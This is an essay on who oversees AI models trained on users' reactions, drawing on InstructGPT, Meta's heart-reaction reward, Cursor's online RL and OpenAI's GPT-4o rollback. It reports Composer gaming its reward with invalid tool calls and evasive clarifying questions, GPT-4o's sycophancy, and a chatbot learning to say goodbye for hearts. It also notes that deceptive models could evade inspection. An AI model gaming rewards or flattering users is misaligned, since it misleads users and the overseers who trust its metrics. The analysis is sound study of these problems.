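# Who is the overseer when millions of user reactions become a training signal

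## What an overseer does, and what changes when users' reactions train the model

People who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and OpenAI can use the click to train a later version of the model. Chatbots and coding assistants produce many such records. A *user signal* is any recorded user action that a company takes as evidence about an output, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji, an edit to a suggested passage, an annoyed follow-up message, or a return visit the next day. *Deployment feedback* means user signals that a company collects from a model in public use and feeds back into its training. To get judgments of outputs for training, companies at first relied on people they had hired and instructed, and it was fairly clear who supervised whom. Deployment feedback comes instead from many millions of users whom nobody appointed.

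Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a landlord may keep a deposit and clicks the thumbs-up on the answer. OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out. If this person has opted out, OpenAI still treats the entire conversation as part of the feedback. Anthropic has a similar rule for its chatbot Claude, and states in *Is my data used for model training* that it stores the whole related conversation when a user presses a thumbs button.

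OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that the company had to withdraw. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system gives each one a numerical rating, called the *reward*, then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI calculates the reward from several signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update of April 2025 added a signal made from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Through such a signal, the click about the deposit very slightly changes the numbers inside the model, and so the answers that other people get to other questions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April because the new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning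 that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The company thinks that the thumbs data probably made this worse.

### The four tasks

An *overseer* of a model in training sets the standard for a good output, judges particular outputs, can correct or stop the model, and is accountable for the result. *Accountability* means having to explain the result and bear consequences for it. One person or body may do all four tasks, or several may divide them, as when a driving examiner passes or fails candidates by rules that a ministry wrote.

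In the deposit example, a good answer might be one that matches the law where the tenant lives, calms the tenant down, or brings the tenant back tomorrow. A thumbs-up does not distinguish between these. Users who click it are most clearly judging the answer, and people disagree about whether they also help set the standard. In its first statement on the GPT-4o episode, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it uses signals such as the thumbs to teach its models how to apply a set of principles. On that description, the company writes the standard and the clicks help apply it. But the two tasks can overlap, because once users' liking adds to the reward, an answer gains by being likeable whether or not it satisfies any written principle.

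Researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, were using the term "overseer" before chatbots became popular. Much of that usage goes back to the researcher Paul Christiano. In one of his early proposals, an agent chooses each action by estimating how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate it after considering it at length. This limits the agent, since it takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer. The rating also reflects careful thought, which a user's click on the way to the next message may not.

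In iterated distillation and amplification, a later proposal by Christiano, an overseer hands parts of a problem to machine-learned assistants. Developers then train a new agent to do what this assisted overseer would want, and repeat the process with the stronger agent. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) identifies two different overseers in the discussion of this scheme. One is a human who has between 15 minutes and a day for each input and whose main qualification is wanting to be helpful. The other accepts only inputs from a finite set, small enough that developers could hope to verify in advance how the overseer behaves on it. The inputs are restricted because a misleading argument or blackmail might corrupt one copy of the overseer, and the damage could spread to the rest of the system. In both versions, someone has to choose the overseer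 carefully.

Christiano also distinguished the overseer from the user, usually picturing the overseer as something like an engineer at Google and the user as a visitor to Google's website. During training, the overseer asks what the agent should do to be *corrigible* (roughly, helpful and open to correction) towards the user it is working for. The user's own question reaches the agent through the overseer's question. Christiano accepted that the user is therefore treated well only if the overseer has suitable motives. A participant in the same discussion doubted that "corrigible" was the right word, since a Google agent would refuse to show users its source code and would certainly not let them modify it or shut it down. Deployment feedback makes Christiano's distinction less clear, because the user's reaction now goes back into the training.

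In other proposals, the overseer inspects the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses a scheme in which a human, helped by an earlier version of the model, periodically examines the new version during training for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. If the inspection finds a problem early enough, the developers can repair the model or try another approach. Users' satisfaction does not replace this inspection, since a deceptive model might still give satisfying answers.

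Companies use the word "oversee" more loosely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) calls the user of Composer, Cursor's programming model, "the person who oversees and directs its actions". That is accurate for a single session, since the programmer sets the task and watches the result. Oversight of a model in training is broader because it affects how the next version behaves for everyone, and a programmer who sends Composer an irritated message may not have that in mind.

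### Hired raters: the case of InstructGPT

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model with a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict human judgements and whose predictions serve as the reward. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Its classic application to a general-purpose language model is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which a model can do very well without following instructions.

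The judgements came from *designated raters* (also called annotators or labelers), people whom a company hires and instructs to judge model outputs. OpenAI hired about 40 of them as contractors, through the platform Upwork and the firm Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test that partly selected for agreement with its researchers. The researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them in flagging toxic, sexual, violent or political text, and how closely the candidates' rankings of outputs matched their own. They also scored candidates' written answers to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, and asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough thresholds were 75 percent agreement and a score of six out of seven, though the final choice was partly subjective.

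The raters received training, detailed instructions for each task and a shared chat room where the researchers answered questions. While producing training data, the raters had to put helpfulness to the user above everything else, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. Some of the guidance was very specific. If a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output had to reject the premise, and calling the matter unclear was not enough.

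After this preparation, raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired without the screening test and whose rankings were not used for training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, and researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed 73 percent of the time. If every pair of outputs divided opinion to the same degree, two random raters would agree about 73 percent of the time when 84 raters in 100 preferred one output and 16 the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. In reality, some pairs are easy to judge and others are close to a coin toss. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it is mostly impossible to tell from the training data which pairs were which.

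The method worked very well by its own measure, raters' preferences. Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a small version, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Raters who had not contributed to the training had much the same preferences.

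Ouyang and colleagues then asked whose preferences the model had learned. They described the group as "mostly our labelers and researchers", not humanity as a whole. The labelers were mainly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers counted themselves because they had written the instructions and settled the doubtful cases. They also counted OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the model was trained on, and noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customers did not represent the public either, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

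Users contributed prompts to InstructGPT's training, but other people judged the answers. Each time customers opened the interface from which the prompts came, a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on their data. The judges had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Users who react to answers to their own prompts don't have to guess what the customer wanted.

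### From comparisons to a reward

The raters saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model, r, gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores yields the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

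If r(A) is 2.5 and r(B) is 1.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 0.73. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice, or 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. An unlikely choice therefore changes the scores more than a likely one. InstructGPT's reward model was trained this way on pairs from about 33,000 prompts.

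Only differences between scores matter in the formula. If every score rose by 10, no probability would change, so a reward of 2.5 doesn't by itself show that an output is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the answers that raters wrote themselves. The scores are easiest to interpret when raters broadly agree, and harder when they split into camps.

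Ordinary users seldom see two answers side by side. A company that wants to learn from their clicks can instead fit a classifier that predicts, from one prompt and one answer, whether the user will react, as Meta's researchers did with the Love emoji. The formula becomes P(reaction) = sigmoid(s), where s is the score for that answer. This score does have an absolute meaning, so at s = −4, about 1.8 percent of users would react.

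However, a classifier trained on reactions to single outputs doesn't measure the same thing as a comparison. In a comparison, the same person chooses between two outputs for the same prompt, so anything the prompt or the person adds equally to both scores cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In a reaction to a single output, those effects remain. A birthday poem may well get more hearts than a correct paragraph about deposits, and some people click often while others never do. The classifier has to separate the quality of the answer from these effects. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a user who clicks nothing may be disappointed or just busy, whereas a rater who places B below A has judged B to be worse.

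### The loop, with users in it

Training of this kind runs in a loop, whatever the source of the judgements. The developer collects signals, fits a reward model to them, updates the language model so that its outputs receive more reward, tests the new version and releases it. People then react to its outputs, and those reactions start the next round. Some developers compute the reward more directly from the signals, without a separate model that compares outputs, but the order is the same.

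The update step needs a brake. In InstructGPT the model wrote a response to a customer's prompt and received the reward model's score minus a penalty:

reward = r(prompt, response) − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, p_start is the probability that the model gave it before this stage began, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty grows as the model drifts towards responses that it was once unlikely to give. Ouyang and colleagues included the term because a reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. Without the penalty, a language model trained to maximize the score can produce outputs that score well but that no rater would want. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that the designers did not want.

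With hired raters, the training loop runs only as fast as people can rank outputs. Using users' reactions makes it much faster. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor puts a version of Composer into its product, gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with it, and turns them into reward signals. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights, tests for regressions and releases the result. Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to the simulated environments in which developers usually train coding models because a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it.

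Daily Dose of Data Science, a site with courses on machine learning, gives two examples of the signals: whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor's evidence that the method works uses much the same two measures. In an *A/B test*, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour, the improved version's edits persisted in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent. These are real gains in what Cursor set out to improve. They are weaker evidence about anything that users do not notice or react to, which the company relies on separate tests to check.

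User signals also enter OpenAI's process at two points. They can form part of the reward, as in April 2025, and they are used during testing, when OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and their patterns of use. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee who co-led the InstructGPT team, thought it risky to put thumbs-up data into the reward at all. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," Lowe wrote in a comment that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) quotes.

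Part of the difficulty is that the people who supply the signals receive no instructions. Before chatbot companies learned from people this way, recommender feeds had long ranked posts and videos by *engagement*, meaning how often and how long people use a product.

| | Raters for InstructGPT | Users of a recommender feed | Users of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they know | That their rankings train a model, and by which written criteria | At most, that the feed adapts to what they do | Whatever they have read in the data policy and the settings |
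| What the company asks of them | To rank several outputs by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness | Usually nothing; it records what they open and watch | Sometimes whether an answer was good, without saying what "good" means |
| What the company pays them | A contractor's fee | Nothing | Nothing, and some of them pay a subscription |

People disagree about who oversees a model that learns from users' reactions. One view is that the users do, because they know what they wanted and see what they got, and their combined reactions steer the model more closely than a few dozen contractors could. Another is that the company does, because it chooses the signals, decides how much each counts and can withdraw a version that turns out badly. Some people think nobody does, because the users don't know what they are jointly bringing about, while the company optimizes a metric and learns its effects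 only afterwards. Others think the role is unfilled and a public procedure would have to create a body to fill it. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether a click expresses what a person would judge good on reflection, and partly about which of the four tasks makes someone the overseer when different parties perform them.

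## The view that the users are the overseers

People who think that users oversee the model usually start by criticizing the reliance on hired raters. A company picks a few dozen contractors, teaches them its guidelines, trains a model to satisfy them, and then releases it to millions of people whom nobody consulted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this works only if the raters want what the users want, an assumption they think fails once a chatbot has a mass public with its own goals, circumstances and values. They want the model to be useful and pleasant to those who talk to it, whom they call "the people who matter most", rather than to satisfy annotators.

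Users also know things that raters have to guess. A tenant who asked about a deposit knows what the lease says and may find out next week whether the advice worked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, contrasts users with annotators, who judge isolated queries in artificial conditions and whose output grows only with the labelling budget. The paper examines WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 percent of user messages, the user was trying again with a correction, a clarification or other feedback, and after the fifth turn the share was 83 percent. Users also differed in what they wanted, so any single set of instructions to raters would disappoint many of them. In a sample of 5,000, about 60 percent preferred expert-level answers and 24 percent preferred answers a beginner could follow,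 while half wanted expansive answers and 36 percent wanted short ones.

There is good evidence that users supply information models lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to hard questions and had a language model insert one error into each. In one case, it removed the condition that limited a database deletion command to inactive accounts. A large and a small model then tried to improve the damaged answers. Adding a simulated user's comment raised the share of errors repaired from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for the large model and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for the small one. With users' complaints from 1,000 real conversations, the rates rose from 70 to 89 percent for the large model and from 26 to 53 percent for the small one.

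Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases from real conversations in which only the version written with the feedback had fixed the problem. A strong model acting as judge preferred that version 34 percent of the time when the large model had written both, and 54 percent when the small one had. A company that replaced its users with an automatic judge would lose some of these corrections. The figures from real conversations are less reliable than those from the inserted errors. An answer counted as fixed if it addressed the complaint, even if the complaint was wrong, and the automatic check for this agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, against 0.81 for the inserted errors).

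On this view, the overseers are the people whose judgements the model is trained on, even though the company builds and runs the training system.

### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes". They considered thumbs, the mood of the next message and whether the person came back the next day, but chose hearts because there are enough of them in total, their meaning is rarely in doubt, and they correlate with continued use. They checked the correlation with a regression on new users, counting people as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-ups the figure was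 5 percent. This can't show that answers that get hearts bring people back, since people who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often send one as they sign off. Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues assembled a million examples in which 100,000 had one. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 or 0 for whether a heart followed. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict that label, and called the result P[Love]. Hearts are about a hundred times as common in this training set as in real use, so the scores aren't the actual probability of a heart, but they can still rank answers. Given one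 answer that received a heart and one that didn't, P[Love] scores the first higher 85 percent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users.

Han and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it learns from single answers instead of comparisons. They took a dataset of annotators' comparisons and randomly kept one answer from each pair, labeled only "accepted" or "rejected". Accuracy was about 3 percent lower than with training on the pairs. The test favors the method, because the labels still came from people who had compared two answers.

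Meta then combined P[Love] with a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both of which it had trained on annotators' judgements. Hired raters therefore stayed in the process. The team trained three versions of a larger Llama model:

| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
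| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Each reward had its own prompts, so P[Love] did not score answers to the prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour. The model wrote four answers to every prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the best score, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. People seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, and P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, so the separate safety reward mattered.

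The changes in hearts come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to about 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 187 hearts per million with the moderate version, so that gain may be tiny, and 187 to 374 with the aggressive one. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

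Helpfulness scores fell as heart reactions rose. Han and colleagues report losses of 4 and 16 percent, but differences between scores of this kind are more informative than percentages. Under the formula for comparisons, a gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means an annotator would prefer a typical baseline answer roughly 56 percent of the time. Someone who believes that users are the proper judges can discount this loss, because the helpfulness score represents the opinion of the raters whose authority is in doubt.

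The goodbyes are harder to dismiss. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often send a heart when they are leaving. Training on P[Love] made the model say goodbye more often, and both versions trained this way asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Users had sent hearts at the end of conversations they enjoyed, but the classifier learned only that hearts and goodbyes go together.

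Most of the other changes were in tone. Answers became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone or style. Hearts therefore gave Meta's users some influence over the chatbot's manner but very little over its accuracy.

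### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Programmers have more reason than most users to care whether an answer is right, because they have to work with the code afterwards. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. It can give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

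0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25 percent. A model that maximises this reward speaks up above the threshold and otherwise stays silent. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers were accepting about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. This helped them, and their own keypresses brought it about. Programmers judge each suggestion, but Cursor set the 25 percent threshold, and so decided that they should put up with three bad suggestions for each good one.

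This kind of training requires reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version are responses to behaviour that has since changed. Cursor therefore releases new versions of Tab to users throughout the day. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Composer, the agent that carries out longer programming tasks, learns from its users in the same way, in cycles of about five hours. An A/B test found longer-lasting edits and fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but waiting times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking in their article on Composer.

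Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that Cursor's software carries out. Cursor at first threw away training examples with invalid calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid call on a task it would probably fail. Composer learned to do this, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

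In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. If uncorrected, this behavior makes the rate of edits fall steeply. Cursor noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

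Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live users gives a model more to exploit, but they think it makes hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, while people trying to get work done are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, they argue, then increasing it "by definition, leads to a better model", and each attempted hack becomes a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training.

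The argument depends almost entirely on the "if". A reward that captured exactly what users want would leave nothing to hack, so every hack is evidence that the reward falls short. While it falls short, a rising reward looks like success, and the bug report has to come from another source. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions through its own record of how often Composer edited code. At Meta, researchers found the problem by reading the answers, while the number of hearts kept rising. The argument is strongest for faults that quickly annoy users, such as a broken tool call. It is weaker for faults that users enjoy, or that they discover only much later, such as a security hole in a program that otherwise runs well. Somebody also has to read the bug report and repair the reward, and a user of Composer can't do that.

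### Learning from follow-up messages and edits

A developer learns very little from a heart or a keypress about what was good or bad. A message such as "I said YES or NO only" is much more specific, and several newer methods use that detail.

Jin and colleagues use a language model to find the messages in WildChat in which a user tries again with feedback. The model in training then rewrites its earlier answer in response, and the rewrite is paired with the original as the preferred answer. The method also summarizes each user's past conversations in a short persona, such as someone who likes numbers and statistics, and trains on the pairs together with the personas. For requests that drew no follow-up, a variant has the model write 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst. Ten people each judged 50 turns of conversation, and they preferred the models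 trained in these two ways to the original Llama model 72.6 and 74.0 percent of the time, respectively.

Much of the improvement did not depend on the users' comments. In a separate test, an automatic judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained model won 32.5 percent of the comparisons. A model trained on fresh attempts, written without the old answer or the user's comment, won 46.3 percent, and one trained on rewrites that took the comment into account won 52.0 percent. Filtering mattered even more. When Jin and colleagues left out the reward models that screen the rewrites for quality, the gain on their user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. They explain that raw interactions contain harmful feedback, poor prompts and complaints that contradict the same user's earlier requests. In practice, the reward models, rather than the users, determine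 which complaints the model learns from.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and without a reward model. They show the model the conversation as it stood when it answered, and then again with the user's next message added. At each token of the original answer they compare the two probabilities:

A = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ]

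Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer before the token. Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the comma had a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.05 given the complaint, A is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the user instead moves on to an unrelated question, the two probabilities are almost equal and the model barely changes.

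Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset selected for signs of feedback. Its scores rose slightly on all five main benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model follows instructions, its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead raised that score to 50.7 percent, but lowered the score on hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The method had a much larger effect when it adapted a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original more than 85 percent of the time after only 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adjusted.

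They also prove that, under idealised assumptions about how people respond and how the model interprets them, this training maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. So far as those assumptions hold, the result expresses mathematically the view that the users are the overseers. But the method does not distinguish honest from hostile feedback, as Kleine Buening and colleagues point out, so a determined user could steer a model towards evasive or unsafe answers.

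Edits are in some ways easier to interpret than messages. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When the system offers a suggestion, it records the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code that appears between them as the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the system treats the code in between as the correct answer. A language model trims this to the part the programmer needed at that moment, other checks remove faulty code, passwords and the like, and the completion model trains on what remains.

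Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. A system can raise that figure by making fewer suggestions, but the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. Among outside users, whose code was not used in training, acceptance rose from 25.0 to 37.6 percent. These figures compare the system with an earlier model trained on static data, in a product the team was continually adjusting, so they isolate the effect of the training less well than a randomised trial would.

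Dong and colleagues give an unusually strong reason for trusting users. They call programmers "accountable stakeholders" who have to make the code work and therefore correct flawed suggestions. They concede that the code a programmer leaves in place may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround, which the system would then copy as if it were correct.

### How much of the overseer's work users do

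Users judge outputs, often from a better position than anyone else, but they can only judge what they can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do simulated shopping and customer-service tasks by day, and each night trained them on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one arrangement, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated users' reactions. One version of it treated polite thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. In the customer-service tasks, the customer couldn't see whether the agent had done what it promised. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly there, yet 80 percent of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. That figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, since the models were tiny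 and the customers simulated. The explanation applies more widely, because a reaction can't contain information that the user didn't have. A quick reaction may also differ from what the same person would think on reflection.

It is less clear whether users also set the standard. Han and colleagues write that the reward from hearts is "defined by users, not by researchers", and this is partly right. Nobody at Meta had to write a guideline in favour of exclamation marks, since the preference for them came from the hearts. But Meta chose hearts over thumbs, partly because hearts correlated more closely with retention, and Meta set their weight. A user who cared mainly about accuracy could not express that with a heart. Companies also train on material that involves no users. Cursor, for example, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

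Much of what users ask for isn't meant as a standard for anyone else. Before their experiment with real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the feedback, and it classified only 47.9 percent as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, a model used by millions should follow that instruction in that conversation but not learn to make everyone's pasta recipes vegan. The view that users are the overseers is therefore much more convincing for a model that adapts to one person, because that person lives with the result. In a shared model, each user's reactions affect the responses that strangers get, and some people react far more often than others.

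The underlying disagreement is about whether people can set a standard without knowing it. Users set part of the standard if being the source of the preferences a model learns is enough, but they mostly do not if setting a standard means deciding what the model should be good at and being able to revise that decision.

The programmers in Dong and colleagues' study are accountable to an employer or a customer for their code, but not for the completion model that learns from it. If the model picks up one programmer's workaround and repeats it in a thousand other projects, nobody will ask that programmer to explain. Likewise, nobody will ask a person who sent a heart in response to a cheerful goodbye to explain what a model learned from it.

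### What users have agreed to

Users at most agree to let a company use their data, whereas hired raters accept a job. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train its models on data from individual users of its coding assistant Copilot unless they opted out. The data includes prompts, outputs, code snippets and the surrounding context. It also includes file names, repository structure and user feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, argued that data from real use improves the models, and that data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates.

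Other companies have different rules for using people's data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions when a user has Privacy Mode off, but not when it is on. Anthropic uses chats to improve Claude if the user has allowed it, and may keep rated conversations for up to five years. Meta's researchers analysed de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service, and an internal review board judged that the study posed minimal risk.

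Someone can accept any of these terms without knowing that reacting with a heart at the end of a chat will train a model to say goodbye. Permission to use data is a weak basis for calling people overseers, and the companies are not really asking them to take on that role. A defender of the view could answer that voters and shoppers also influence results they don't foresee. But voters know they are voting, while a user who deletes a suggested line of code is usually just trying to fix the code.

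Sharing the data also carries a risk. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, reported that an attacker had copied records of coding sessions from storage that Cursor shared with a supplier, Fireworks. The records came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train on them. The theft exposed the records of fewer than 0.05 percent of users. A few records contained login credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of the tools Cursor's staff use. Cursor apologised, cut off the supplier's access and told the affected users which credentials to replace.

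### Leaving

Users cannot reverse an update the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, but they can leave. People who hold this view consider that a form of control, perhaps the most effective one. A company whose model gets worse loses customers, and it watches closely for signs of this. Meta was interested in heart reactions partly because they were linked to retention. Programmers can often switch easily to a rival tool, so a company that learns from its users every few hours has a strong reason to keep them satisfied.

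Leaving gives users only crude control, however, because the company can't tell from a departure why the user left. It also changes whose reactions train the model. Suppose that 70 of 100 users like a chatty assistant and 30 dislike it, so approval is 70 percent. If 20 of the 30 leave, approval rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant is no better. The next round of training then uses reactions from people who, on average, like chattiness more. The company may notice the departures in its retention figures, but judging by the reactions alone, chattiness will seem to have become more popular.

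People can also stay and refuse to let the company train on their data. This protects their privacy but takes away their influence, and the customers who are most careful with their data are the most likely to refuse. GitHub does not apply its new policy to Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. If users oversee Copilot through their data, these organisations have understandably given up their share of that oversight.

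A user's data can also continue to affect a model after the user stops sharing it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collects detailed data from users who agree to share it and keeps it for a year. If a user stops sharing, the company may continue training on the earlier data until it expires, and may keep using a model trained on that data even after deleting the data.

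## The view that the company is the overseer

JetBrains set its own rule for how long it may train on programmers' data after they stop sharing it. People who think the company is the overseer see it making the rules at every stage of training. Users supply reactions, but the company decides which ones to use, how much weight to give them, which conversations to leave out and whether to release the resulting model. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down has no part in these decisions and usually never hears of them.

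OpenAI describes its own training in much the same way. In its longer account of the GPT-4o episode, the company wrote that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves after training. It is always trying new signals and has found that each has its quirks.

OpenAI also writes the standard, its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to the same constraints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the Spec is still the only source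 of instructions at the highest level of authority. Users can override many lower-level defaults, but they cannot change the rules at the highest level.

In an explanation of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says that its models should follow instructions from the company, developers and users in an order of authority. It doesn't want to train them to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be ruling on moral questions very broadly. The order of authority leaves people a lot of freedom in how they use a finished model, but OpenAI drew it up, and it gives them no authority over the training.

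### How a weight decides between two answers

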